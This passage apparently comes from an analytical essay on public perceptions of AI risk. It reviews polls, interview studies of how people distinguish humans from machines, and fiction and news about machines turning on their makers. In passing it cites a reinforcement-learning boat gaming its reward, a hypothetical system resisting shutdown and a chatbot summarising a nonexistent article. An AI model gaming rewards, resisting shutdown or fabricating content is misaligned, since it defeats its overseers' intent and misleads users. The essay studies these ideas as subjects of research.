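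Open questions don't give respondents a scenario to react to. When Roy Morgan asked Australians in 2025 why AI creates more problems than it solves, the five most common reasons were weaker thinking and creativity, errors, environmental damage, misinformation and lost jobs. Some rejected the idea that AI itself creates problems, including one who wrote, "AI doesn't create problems. People do." Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on an American online panel, lists inaccurate information, malicious use by bad actors and insufficient regulation as the main reasons people consider AI unsafe. Neither list includes AI with hostile goals.

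SARA's respondents ranked unsafe and misaligned AI first when they saw it on a list. The open answers suggest that few people would have raised it without one. Still, the open questions were about AI's problems in general, and people tend to mention problems they have run into. Someone who writes about a chatbot's wrong answers may also fear extinction, as a quarter of Roy Morgan's sample did.

### Opinions formed on the spot

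Many people had probably never considered whether AI might cause extinction until a pollster asked. Rethink Priorities warns that such questions may produce "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up to be helpful. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 34 percent of Americans said they understood little or nothing about what AI is.

If people have no firm opinion, small cues in the questionnaire should affect their answers a great deal. A possible example is Monmouth University's early 2023 poll, which described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". In that poll, 9 percent of respondents expected more good than harm, compared with 48 percent in a Rethink Priorities poll that did not use the description. The description may well have brought hostile robots to mind, but the two polls also differed in their samples and answer options.

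In YouGov's own tests, by contrast, changing the questions made little difference. An earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 Americans asked about a pause in AI development, mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity", before it asked about extinction. After critics complained that this might frighten people, YouGov moved the pause question to the end, added eight other causes of extinction and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. The share who were concerned was 46 percent both times. Support for a pause was also similar across three randomly assigned wordings, at between 57 and 61 percent.

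A steady percentage shows that the public reacts consistently to the idea of AI causing human extinction, but not that individuals have thought about it. A vague unease learned from the same films and headlines would produce equally steady numbers. Interviewing the same people again a few months later would better test whether they have thought about it.

Offering a "don't know" option also affects the results. About a quarter of respondents chose it when the Centre for the Governance of AI asked about jobs. Roy Morgan's 25 percent yes and 75 percent no add up to 100, so its figures don't show how many people were undecided.

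### Whose goals cause the harm?

Most of these questions do not measure fear of misalignment. AIMS, YouGov, Roy Morgan and Rethink Priorities all asked about extinction from AI without saying whether a person or the AI system would be trying to cause it.

A few polls have come closer to measuring fear of misaligned AI. The Yahoo/YouGov question about AI becoming too advanced to control measures fear of losing control, but doesn't specify what the AI would then do. Brauner and colleagues' scenario "AI considers humans as a threat" attributes the danger to the AI itself, but a system can be misaligned without regarding anyone as a threat, as the racing boat was. Quinnipiac University Poll had respondents choose between harm by people and harm by AI agents, so the answers show which they fear more but not how much they fear either.

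In its 2018 survey, the Centre for the Governance of AI listed "value alignment" as one of 13 problems, separately from surveillance, cyberattacks and the failure of critical AI systems. On average, respondents gave value alignment a 60 percent chance of affecting large numbers of Americans, compared with 69 percent for surveillance and 55 percent for critical failures. They rated all 13 problems as about equally important, which suggests that respondents may not think about misalignment separately even when a poll lists it that way.

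A clearer question would keep the harm the same and change only the cause. For example, a pollster could ask, "How likely, if at all, is each of the following in the next 20 years?"

| Statement shown to respondents | Fear it measures |
|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to kill millions of people. | Misuse |
| An AI system kills millions of people while pursuing aims that nobody intended it to have. | Misalignment |
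| An AI system kills millions of people because of a technical fault. | Malfunction |
| People can no longer correct or switch off a powerful AI system. | Loss of control |

Respondents would see the statements in random order and rate each from "not at all likely" to "very likely", with a "don't know" option. A person who fears terrorists with chatbots would rate the first statement high and the second low. Someone who fears both could rate both high. The habit of agreeing would raise all four ratings by about the same amount, so it would largely cancel out when researchers compare one person's answers.

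This item also has a weakness, because its second statement introduces an idea that is new to some respondents, who may picture a robot that resents people. Before using it, researchers would need to interview a few dozen people to find out how they understand "aims that nobody intended".

### Who pays and who answers

Several organisations that publish AI polls also campaign for AI rules. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Roy Morgan ran its 2023 poll with the Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian group whose coordinator used the results to argue that the government should regulate without delay.

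A sponsor's interest is a good reason to read a poll's question closely, but it doesn't make the result wrong. The Campaign for AI Safety would presumably have welcomed a high number, yet its 20 percent figure is among the lowest in the table. Roy Morgan's 2025 release, which lists no partner, gives a higher figure.

Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) is a better example of how a poll can help a campaign. When the pollsters removed the option of a balanced approach and made Australians choose between minimal and strict rules, 69 percent chose strict ones. This is useful evidence of which extreme people prefer, but it would be misleading in a headline because it leaves out everyone who wanted something in between.

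The choice of respondents can also affect a poll's results. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) examined how 112 studies of public opinion on AI found their participants. Forty-three percent used online samples with no attempt to match the population. Only 18 percent used probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) used a probability-based panel for its surveys on AI.

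Most of the polls in the table relied on online volunteers and then adjusted the results to match the country's population. AIMS used commercial panels and census data. YouGov gives more weight to people from groups that are underrepresented in its panel, and in its August 2025 survey the most heavily weighted respondent counted almost 100 times as much as the least heavily weighted one. Such adjustments can correct for age or education, but they cannot fully correct for other differences between people who join survey panels and people who don't.

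It isn't clear whether online panels overstate or understate public concern. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63 percent of frequent AI users were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 percent of people who never used AI, so a panel with too many technology enthusiasts would overstate concern. But Rethink Priorities found that people who seldom use the internet tend to be more concerned, so a panel with too few of them would understate it.

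Anthis and colleagues repeated YouGov's "concerned" question word for word and got 51.5 percent instead of 46. That difference of five or six points gives a rough idea of how much the sample matters, and it is small compared with the differences that changing the question produces.

### How to read a poll on AI risk

A few checks catch most of these problems:

- Read the exact question and the full set of answers. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a British survey in which 28 percent saw more risks than benefits in AI. That sounds optimistic until one learns that only 14 percent saw more benefits, while 43 percent considered the two equal.
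- Look for a deadline. Without one, "likely" may refer to any time in the future.
- If people were agreeing with a statement, find out whether anyone tested the opposite statement.
- Treat a rating as a measure of how many people accept that a danger exists, and a forced choice as a measure of how it ranks. Neither can stand in for the other.
- Check whether the question names the AI system's own aims as the cause.
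- Measure change only with identical questions. YouGov's "concerned" item gave 46 percent in April 2023 and 43 percent that November, according to YouGov (2023). By late 2024 it had fallen to 36 percent, as MarketingProfs reports. Anyone who compared the first figure with Roy Morgan's 25 percent instead would have seen a collapse in public fear that never took place.

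## How people draw the line between humans and machines

Polls about AI usually ask how worried people are and seldom ask what kind of thing they think AI is. In *Ontological Boundaries Between Humans and Computers and the Implications for Human-Machine Communication*, Guzman (2020) asked 73 American adults, "What is the difference between humans and computers?" and had them answer in their own words.

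The interviews came from two projects, one on voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and the other on software that writes news stories. Guzman recruited people in libraries, transit stations and other public places in a large Midwestern city, and grouped the answers that made the same point. Nobody saw a list of options, so people came up with the six main differences themselves.

| Difference | Share of participants | An answer of this kind |
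|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 44% | "Humans can think. Computers can compute." |
| Emotion | 44% | "the difference is definitely emotions" |
| Autonomy | 26% | "A computer has to be told every single thing to do." |
| Origin | 18% | "computers are made by humans" |
| Tool or tool-user | 14% | "computers are a tool to help us assemble information" |
| Inherent flaws | 12% | "humans are more flawed" |

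The shares add up to more than 100 percent because over half of the participants named at least two differences. Participants often based one difference on another, usually on origin. Several reasoned that because people build computers, a computer can only follow its programming and has no will of its own. A woman whom Guzman calls Janet thought that computers lacked emotion for the same reason. Participants didn't always see origin as an advantage for humans, though. Brenda thought computers might go farther than people "because they never get tired."

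The line between humans and machines was already blurring for emotion and intelligence. Rosa, who enjoyed telling Siri jokes, described it as "bridging the line between technology and human emotions", though she noticed that it often missed sarcasm. Others insisted that a computer could only imitate a feeling. Most people who brought up intelligence saw a difference of degree, but they disagreed about whether humans or machines were more intelligent. Carol thought human brains were smarter, while Nicki sometimes checked with Siri after asking a person. Guzman describes no similar blurring for autonomy.

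Two-thirds of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree and most lived in a city, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what Americans in general would say. The interviews also predate ChatGPT. Dolores, who gave the answer about autonomy in the table, avoided Siri because she thought computers weren't smart enough to hold a conversation.

### Three older accounts of the boundary

Scholars had studied this boundary for decades before Guzman's interviews. In *The Second Self* (1984), the sociologist Sherry Turkle described children arguing about whether electronic toys were alive and whether a game that beat them had cheated. Turkle concluded that people use computers to work out what they themselves are. When people compared humans with computers instead of animals, the ability to feel seemed special, rather than the ability to reason.

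In his 1993 book *The Fourth Discontinuity*, the historian Bruce Mazlish argued that people should stop looking for a sharp break between humans and machines, since humans and their tools had developed together. He considered this break no more real than three that earlier thinkers had challenged. Copernicus had removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin had placed humans among the animals, and Freud had argued that conscious reason does not fully govern the mind.

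The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that people create the boundary between humans and machines through the ways they design, describe and use machines, so it can fall in different places in different settings. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a study of 22 people who talked with a chatbot named Day, offers a small example. Six of them set boundaries that they expected Day to respect, and one said that an AI should not "pretend to be a real person". Day was able to keep up such a pretence, so the participant was setting a rule for how a machine should behave rather than describing what it can do.

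### What has moved since chatbots spread

In recent interviews, some people placed chatbots on neither side of the line between humans and machines. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), a 25-year-old woman called ChatGPT "something in-between" a tool and a human, and a 35-year-old man admitted he automatically treated it as a person even though he knew it was an AI. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) describes users who went back and forth between seeing a chatbot as a partner and as "just a machine".

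Some people are still certain of the distinction between humans and machines. A participant in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), a study of interviews conducted by AI, couldn't imagine it changing: "it's either you're speaking to a bot, or you're not." These studies can identify which views exist but can't establish how common each one is, particularly when the participants already have an AI companion.

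Anthis and colleagues asked Americans in 2021 and 2023 to rate how far AI systems had certain mental abilities, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rose from 62.7 to 67.1 for thinking analytically and from 33.7 to 36.5 for having feelings, and the gap between them barely changed. Psychologists call the first kind of ability agency, which covers planning and acting, and the second experience, which covers sensations and feelings. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reviews earlier studies and finds the same pattern in most of them. In one, people credited every AI system they rated with more agency than a human fetus but less than a frog.

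The comparisons people choose have changed faster. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) collected almost 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. They scored how human-like each metaphor was by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" scores high because "he is a teacher" is much more natural than "it is a teacher". Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34 percent and warmth by 41 percent.

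A person who compares AI to a teacher may only mean that it explains things well, so the 34 percent figure doesn't show that belief in machine minds has risen. But the metaphors became warmer as they became more human, which suggests that blurring the line between humans and machines isn't frightening in itself.

In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, 64.4 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology would "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not", while 18.6 percent disagreed (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*).

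### Why the same line can reassure or alarm

Firmly believing that machines differ from humans can make people more or less afraid of AI, depending on which difference they have in mind.

The reassuring argument is that computers do what they are told because people build and program them. On this view, a machine that only follows instructions has no aims of its own, so it cannot turn against anyone, and any harm it causes is the fault of a user or a programmer. In *The Eternal Robot*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2020) describe a general version of this position, known as "robots are nothing but machines", which holds that a robot can never go beyond what its designer put into it.

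This is a good argument against a robot that comes to resent its owners, but it does not rule out misalignment. The racing boat had no will of its own and still did something nobody wanted. Dolores told Guzman that a computer can't think, "that didn't work, so let me try something else," but reinforcement learning, the method behind the boat's behaviour, consists largely of trying different actions. Another participant, Jaheim, trusted computers because they do what people tell them to the best of their ability, but the boat's unwanted behaviour came from following the reward it was given.

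One argument for fearing AI is that machines have no emotions. People hold back from hurting one another partly because they can imagine the other person's pain. A machine lacks this restraint, so if it became powerful it might do terrible things without hesitation. Devon, who had a background in neuroscience, thought a computer would consider cutting a baby in half a solution, referring to the biblical story in which King Solomon proposed this to find out which of two women was the mother.

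A machine's lack of feeling makes it dangerous only if it can act without someone directing each step. A pocket calculator has no sympathy, but people don't fear it. When someone does direct the machine, the danger comes from that person. Not everyone regards emotion as a safeguard, either. Amy, another participant in Guzman's study, considered humans "irrational and erratic" and preferred machines for some very hard decisions.

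Dolores and Devon could therefore agree that computers have no feelings and still disagree about the danger, because their arguments differ on whether a computer can act on its own. Someone who believes that a machine can only do what it is told has no reason to fear that it will pursue goals against human interests, however cold or clever they think it is. Once they accept that it can act on its own, its lack of human feeling becomes a reason to worry.

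### How much autonomy misalignment requires

Autonomy can mean choosing one's own goals or finding one's own way to a goal someone else has set. Misalignment in the technical sense requires only the second. The boat's designers chose the reward, for example, and the software found its own way to earn it in the lagoon.

Most people seem to use the more demanding meaning of autonomy. For *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) asked Americans what autonomy involves. The answers centred on having free will, controlling oneself, not depending on others, making one's own choices and revising one's goals. Someone who defines autonomy this way could correctly decide that a chatbot has no free will and then wrongly conclude that it can't be misaligned.

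The public is divided on whether AI can do more than follow human instructions. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 41.5 percent agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", 33.3 percent disagreed and the rest took neither side. The survey's descriptions of AI may have influenced answers in both directions, because respondents first read that some AI technologies can work without human supervision, and later that generative AI "is a tool".

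People who believe AI only follows orders may still hold it responsible for what it does. Sixty-five percent of respondents agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. That figure and the 41.5 percent who believed AI only follows orders add up to more than 100 percent, so at least some respondents held both views. They may have been thinking of the company behind the system, or they may not have a settled view.

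Anthis and colleagues asked more directly about goals. In 2023, Americans gave language models an average of 42.8 out of 100 for having their own motivations, 41.6 for deciding their own goals, 44.1 for seeking power and 51.4 for being friendly with humans. Averages near the middle could mean that most people were unsure or that they were split between high and low scores. In a separate question, people rated how far the average AI has intentions at about 4 out of 10, with no significant change since 2021, although they had come to see AI as somewhat better at thinking.

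People tend to assume that an AI with feelings is also autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues described a fictional office assistant called Corion to 256 people. Some read that Corion had moods and had felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze came in, while others read that it felt nothing. Neither description mentioned independence, but the first group rated Corion's autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, Corion was described as switching itself on and deciding to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. This raised ratings of its ability to feel by about 30 points. Across the whole series of experiments, autonomy increased people's sense that AI was threatening more than sentience did.

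In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found that 59 percent of American adults considered AI with subjective experience more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, while 14 percent disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46 percent agreed and 25 percent disagreed. These results would be surprising if people mainly feared machines for their lack of feeling. Perhaps people assume that a machine that can feel pleasure will also want things and act to get them.

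In the same survey, from May 2024, most of the public thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Most researchers did not think it necessary for any of the abilities the survey listed. People who are sure that machines will never have subjective experience may therefore be falsely reassured that AI will remain less capable, and less dangerous, than researchers expect.

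### An evenly divided public

In June 2025, Gallup asked American adults to choose between two descriptions of AI. According to Gallup's *AI*, 49 percent considered the technology "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use to improve their lives. Another 49 percent considered it "very different from the technological advancements that came before" and a threat to humans and society.

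Each answer to Gallup's question combines a claim about what AI is with a claim about what it will do, so the results may not reflect a public split between the reassuring argument and the alarming one. Neither answer fits a person who believes that AI is completely new and will cure cancer, or one who considers it an ordinary technology that will do ordinary damage, as the car did. Because the wording ties difference to danger, the results can't show that seeing AI as different makes people afraid. The threat could as easily be lost jobs or fake videos as a machine with its own goals.

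People can call AI just another technology and still expect it to have large effects. Fifty-nine percent of respondents thought AI would reduce the need for humans to do important or creative work, so at least some of those who called it just another technology must have agreed.

The answers differed little by age or gender but a great deal by how often people used generative AI. Seventy-one percent of daily users called it just another advance, compared with 35 percent of those who never used it. Using a chatbot for tasks like shopping lists may well make it seem more like a tool. People who already saw AI as a tool were probably also more willing to try it.

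Acceptance of AI has not so far grown with use, although Gallup suggested it might. Rutgers University found that 68 percent of Americans use AI for personal purposes, up from 45 percent in late 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that more people consider themselves knowledgeable about AI than in 2024, but more also believe it does more harm than good. Katherine Ognyanova, who coauthored the Rutgers report, observed that using a tool is different from trusting it fully.

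### Redefining what makes humans special

People also redraw the line when machines gain new abilities. Ullrich and colleagues point out that playing chess, playing Go and recognising faces all seemed to require intelligence until computers could do them, and then each began to look like mere calculation.

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists at Stanford University, tested whether news about AI changes what people consider essential to being human. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they listed 20 human traits. AI seemed to share ten of them, such as using logic and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and having desires. About 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each trait was to being human.

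Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits higher. They did not rate logic or the other shared traits lower, although the researchers had expected them to. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that they collected the data before ChatGPT became widely known and wonder whether people who now use such tools every day would react the same way.

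The list of distinctively human attributes includes desires, and many people who fear that AI will turn on them imagine a system with desires of its own. The experiment did not test whether reading about AI made people more confident that machines have no desires. If reading about AI does have that effect, progress in AI could make some readers feel safer even as the systems become more capable.

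A set of Chinese experiments seems to contradict the finding about shared traits. In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) told some participants that robots had remarkable agency and others that robots were still limited. They then asked whether abilities such as planning and thought were more essential for robots or for humans, on a scale from 1 (robots) to 7 (humans). The average was 4.65 among people who had read about highly capable robots and 5.20 among the others. Xu and colleagues conclude that people protect their sense of being special by giving up agency as a defining human trait.

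The scale compares humans with robots, which allows a simpler explanation. Participants who have just learned that robots plan well might answer closer to the middle because planning now seems more essential to robots, even if they still think it is just as essential to people. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans, so their result is easier to interpret.

Only 18 percent of Guzman's participants mentioned origin, but it seems to matter to people even when every other difference between humans and machines is removed. Ullrich and colleagues divided 481 people between two thought experiments. Some imagined a human whose parts and abilities, including the brain, emotions and logical thinking, were replaced in 20 steps by robotic ones that worked equally well. Others imagined a robot that gradually received human parts. Even after the last step, participants did not consider the former robot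 fully human or the former human fully a robot. Many explained that the robot had an unnatural origin, or that it would remain what it had been at the start however many parts were exchanged. People who think this way could come to believe that a machine reasons, feels and chooses its own goals, and still not consider it human.

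## Stories of machines that turn on their makers

Fiction has long featured machines that think and choose for themselves but are not considered human. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", is about artificial workers who rise up and wipe out humanity. In the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war against the people who built it. These widely known plots may be why people fear AI, or they may just give people a way to describe a fear they already have.

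### Four hopes and four fears

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction that imagine AI. They sorted the ideas into four hopes, each paired with a fear.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI helps people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity |
| Ease: people no longer have to work | Obsolescence: nobody needs human workers |
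| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need one another |
| Dominance: AI gives people power over others | Uprising: AI turns against them |

Whether the hope or the fear in each pair comes true depends on control. An army has dominance while it commands its intelligent weapons, but faces an uprising if it loses command of them. In a Cambridge lecture, Dihal explained that this control is so fragile because people's hopes for AI require machines with humanlike qualities, which would also let the machines choose not to fulfil those hopes. A weapon that can win a battle without orders, for example, may be able to decide whom to fight.

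Of the four fears, uprising is the closest to goal misalignment, because the AI acts against people's interests. But the resemblance is mostly in the outcome. Dihal's machine refuses to do what people want, which the racing boat never did. Some stories about ease come closer to the technical cause of misalignment. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots built to serve people and guard them from harm end up forbidding almost everything that carries a risk. They do this because they follow their instructions much further than their maker intended, not because they bear a grudge.

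Not all AI films end in revolt. *Metaphors of symbiosis* (Molesworth, Grigore and colleagues, 2025) interprets 15 of them, including *RoboCop*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *WALL-E*. In some, humans and AI compete for work, in others they benefit each other, and in others one lives off the other like a parasite.

### What the British public made of the stories

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain online about the four hopes and four fears. The survey was weighted to match the population and took place before ChatGPT was released. The 85 percent who had heard of AI read one sentence about each hope and fear. They said whether they had come across the idea in the media or in conversation, then rated on ten-point scales how they felt about it and how likely it was to come true.

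| Fear | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 12% |

Respondents read that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Forty-five percent were concerned, only 7 percent were excited, and 16 percent thought it unlikely. The sentence did not describe an uprising or mention what the computers would do or what goals they would have. The 45 percent were concerned about powerful machines in general, and it is unknown how many of them had a hostile machine in mind.

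In the table, less than half as many people had heard of alienation as of uprising, yet slightly more were concerned about it. People can evidently start to worry about an idea when they read about it in a survey. This is only a rough check on whether hearing a story makes people afraid of it, because the descriptions of alienation and obsolescence overlapped by mistake, and because it compares ideas rather than individuals.

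Familiarity matches the likelihood ratings better, since the fears rank in the same order in both columns. Hearing a story often may make it seem more plausible, or the media may spend more time on developments that really are more likely.

When 622 respondents explained in their own words what AI is, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned a film, a series or fiction in general. This is only weak evidence that fiction doesn't matter, because someone explaining what AI is has little reason to discuss what it might do one day.

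In Cave and Dihal's pairs of hopes and fears, whether a hope turns into a fear depends on control, but 62 percent of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some blamed companies or politicians who they said never listen, and others thought technology advances whatever anyone does.

### Loss of control in the news

People also encounter the idea of runaway AI in newspapers. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph and marked the hopes and fears in it. The share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study.

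This increase comes from only 231 mentions in 30 years. A mention counted if at least one of the three workers marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about one in five of the marked paragraphs did not express that fear. They also defined loss of control with examples from films, "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios". A worker following this definition could easily have skipped an article about software that quietly pursued the wrong goal.

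Even so, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period. The link between AI and science fiction in the newspaper's subject keywords was strongest in the early 1990s, long before the fear of losing control became common. So the later rise in that fear doesn't seem to have come from journalists writing more about films.

Later counts use different categories, so they cannot show whether the share has kept rising, but they do show how the fear ranks among other risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify the harms in 12,385 online articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. In the United States, 20 percent of the articles covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, compared with 37 percent for social, economic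 and environmental harm and 31 percent for misuse. The 20 percent is an upper limit for loss of control, because the category includes software that is merely unreliable.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, treats existential risks as a separate category. That category ranked fifth of six in news from 27 countries over the same period, ahead of only environmental risks.

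Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, extends the record to the end of 2025. Articles that mentioned both AI and risk grew from 0.31 percent of everything *The Wall Street Journal* published in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025. Shen used software to sort these articles into topics and matched the topics to a standard list of seven kinds of risk. The results included privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and social, economic and environmental harm, but not failures of AI systems themselves. A business newspaper may cover that subject less than other newspapers do, and this kind of sorting can also absorb a small topic into a larger one.

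ChatGPT's release changed the tone of the news more than it changed this ranking. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) describes a shift toward a "more cautious and even alarmist stance". However, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports that in Sweden, articles about short-term risks increased the most, while those about long-term risks such as extinction rose only modestly. All these counts end before the warnings of September 2026.

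### Sixty students in Budapest

Unlike surveys and article counts, interviews can show how people use stories when they think about AI. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, for 30 to 60 minutes each. They interviewed half between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025. None were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and only 15 said they liked science fiction.

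The interviewers first asked the students to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI and robots, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students expected to happen. This distinguished the futures the students could imagine from the ones they thought would happen.

Fifty of the 60 participants mentioned science fiction without being asked. Many thought first of *The Terminator* when they imagined a bad future. One described a civil war between humans and robots in which "everything is in flames", then said this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know. About a third gave a title instead of a description, as in "Like the Matrix!"

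The students found good futures much harder to describe. They hoped for better healthcare or safer countries but gave little detail, and only a few mentioned a positive example from science fiction. Many described slightly improved versions of things that already exist, such as robot vacuum cleaners and smart homes. More than half said the bad future was easier to imagine. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of stories about good futures rather than a lack of hope.

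Even students who avoided science fiction knew its plots from internet jokes and other people. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Only eight students thought science fiction had not influenced them, and seven of those had brought it up unprompted.

Most of the students thought that films exaggerate because a story needs conflict, and they gave the worst scenarios a low probability. When they considered such a future possible, they usually placed it 100 to 200 years away. The most common view was that films contain some truth, "terribly amplified", as one student put it. Only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two found it highly realistic. A few reacted against the films' gloom and became more positive about AI.

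By the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or similar tools and relied less on films. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought using AI had shown how exaggerated the films were. Others wondered what would come next if a chatbot could already talk so fluently.

The students were not a representative sample, even of young Hungarians. Asking people to imagine a terrible future with robots is also likely to make them think of a film, so the figure of 50 out of 60 would probably be lower in a conversation about AI at work. This objection applies less to the imagination gap, because the interviewers asked for a good future in the same way and got much vaguer answers.

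### Warnings that sound like a film

Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real concern about AI because it resembles science fiction. For example, a researcher may warn that an advanced system might resist being switched off. A listener who has learned to think of robot revolts as exaggerated entertainment may dismiss the warning without asking what evidence the researcher has.

This is plausible, but the interviews did not test it, because the students were judging films rather than responding to a researcher's warning. The resemblance might also help the researcher, since most of the students thought there was some truth in the films. An experiment could settle the question by giving two groups the same warning, adding a reference to *The Terminator* for only one group, and comparing how seriously each group took it.

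There is better evidence that people think the danger is in the distant future. If many people in other countries think so too, that would help explain why polls that give no time frame find so much more fear of extinction than polls about the next two decades.

### Do the films cause the fear?

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter used a survey experiment to test whether science fiction affects opinions about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person making the decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse the campaigners of using films to frighten the public. Young and Carpenter describe the experiment in Good Authority, a political science publication.

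Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular science fiction. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more opposed to them.

Neither the name nor the reminder made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. An earlier survey by Carpenter had also found that support for a campaign against the weapons was the same with or without the words "killer robots" in its name. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than others were. Asking the film questions first strengthened this opposition, but only among the most devoted viewers.

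The experiment is good evidence that campaigners' language did not create the opposition. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a lifetime of watching films, because a reminder adds little if people already know the stories, as most Americans do. In a 2016 CBS News survey cited in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), only 19 percent had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Researchers can therefore hardly find an unexposed comparison group.

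The greater opposition among heavy viewers has at least two explanations. The films may have made them wary of armed machines, or people who were already wary may enjoy films about them. Young and Carpenter did not decide who watched what, so their results can't separate the two. The stronger reaction after a reminder is better evidence that films matter, because the order of the questions didn't depend on anyone's taste in films. But that result comes from a small part of the sample, where chance results are more common, and it concerns weapons, which people may oppose without expecting a machine to develop goals of its own.

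In open answers, most respondents gave moral or military reasons for fearing such weapons, and few cited science fiction. But the Budapest students who denied being influenced showed that people don't always know where their ideas come from.

In the Budapest interviews, even students who dislike science fiction think of *The Terminator*, a story they learned without seeking it out. Worried people may choose to watch frightening films, but that cannot explain why these students know the story. Most of them considered the plot improbable, so knowing the story does not mean they fear what happens in it.

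The timing also counts against the claim that films cause the fear. *The Terminator* was almost 40 years old when concern about AI jumped in Pew Research Center's 2023 survey. The arrival of ChatGPT explains such a sudden change much better, though films may still have influenced what people imagined when they started to worry.

A stronger test would randomly assign people to watch either several films about AI revolts or different films, then ask both groups about misalignment months later. Even this would measure only the effect of a few more films on people who had already seen many.

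### Strong and weak narratives

Some researchers' objections to these stories have little to do with fear. *Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) divides accounts of AI into two kinds. Strong narratives give AI humanlike or superhuman abilities, such as consciousness or the power to wage war on humanity. Weak narratives are about what existing systems do and how they affect people.

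Weak and strong narratives can each come from fiction or from real events. Steven Soderbergh's thriller *Kimi* (2022) is a weak narrative because its plot involves an ordinary voice assistant. A strong narrative made the news the same year, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google denied it and fired him, but the story spread widely.

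Bory and colleagues find both kinds in government policy as well. A draft report for the European Parliament suggested thinking of AI as "the fifth element after air, earth, water and fire". The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, lists specific high-risk uses, such as biometrics and border control. Bory and colleagues argue that strong narratives draw attention and money away from present harms such as discrimination and fake images. They give examples but do not measure where the attention or money went.

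Vicsek and Pinter noticed the same division among the Budapest students. The students' bad futures were strong narratives about conscious machines and collapsing societies, set a century or more away, while their good futures were weak narratives about household convenience.

Accounts of misalignment can fall into either category. The racing boat could do only one thing, and the language model that summarised a missing article was an ordinary commercial product, so an accurate account of either is a weak narrative, even though it is about AI pursuing the wrong target. The argument that a future system could overpower humanity is a strong narrative about the same basic problem. People who hear only the strong version may conclude that misalignment is a matter for the distant future, while those who hear only the weak version may take it for a series of amusing bugs.

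### Hatred or a wrong target

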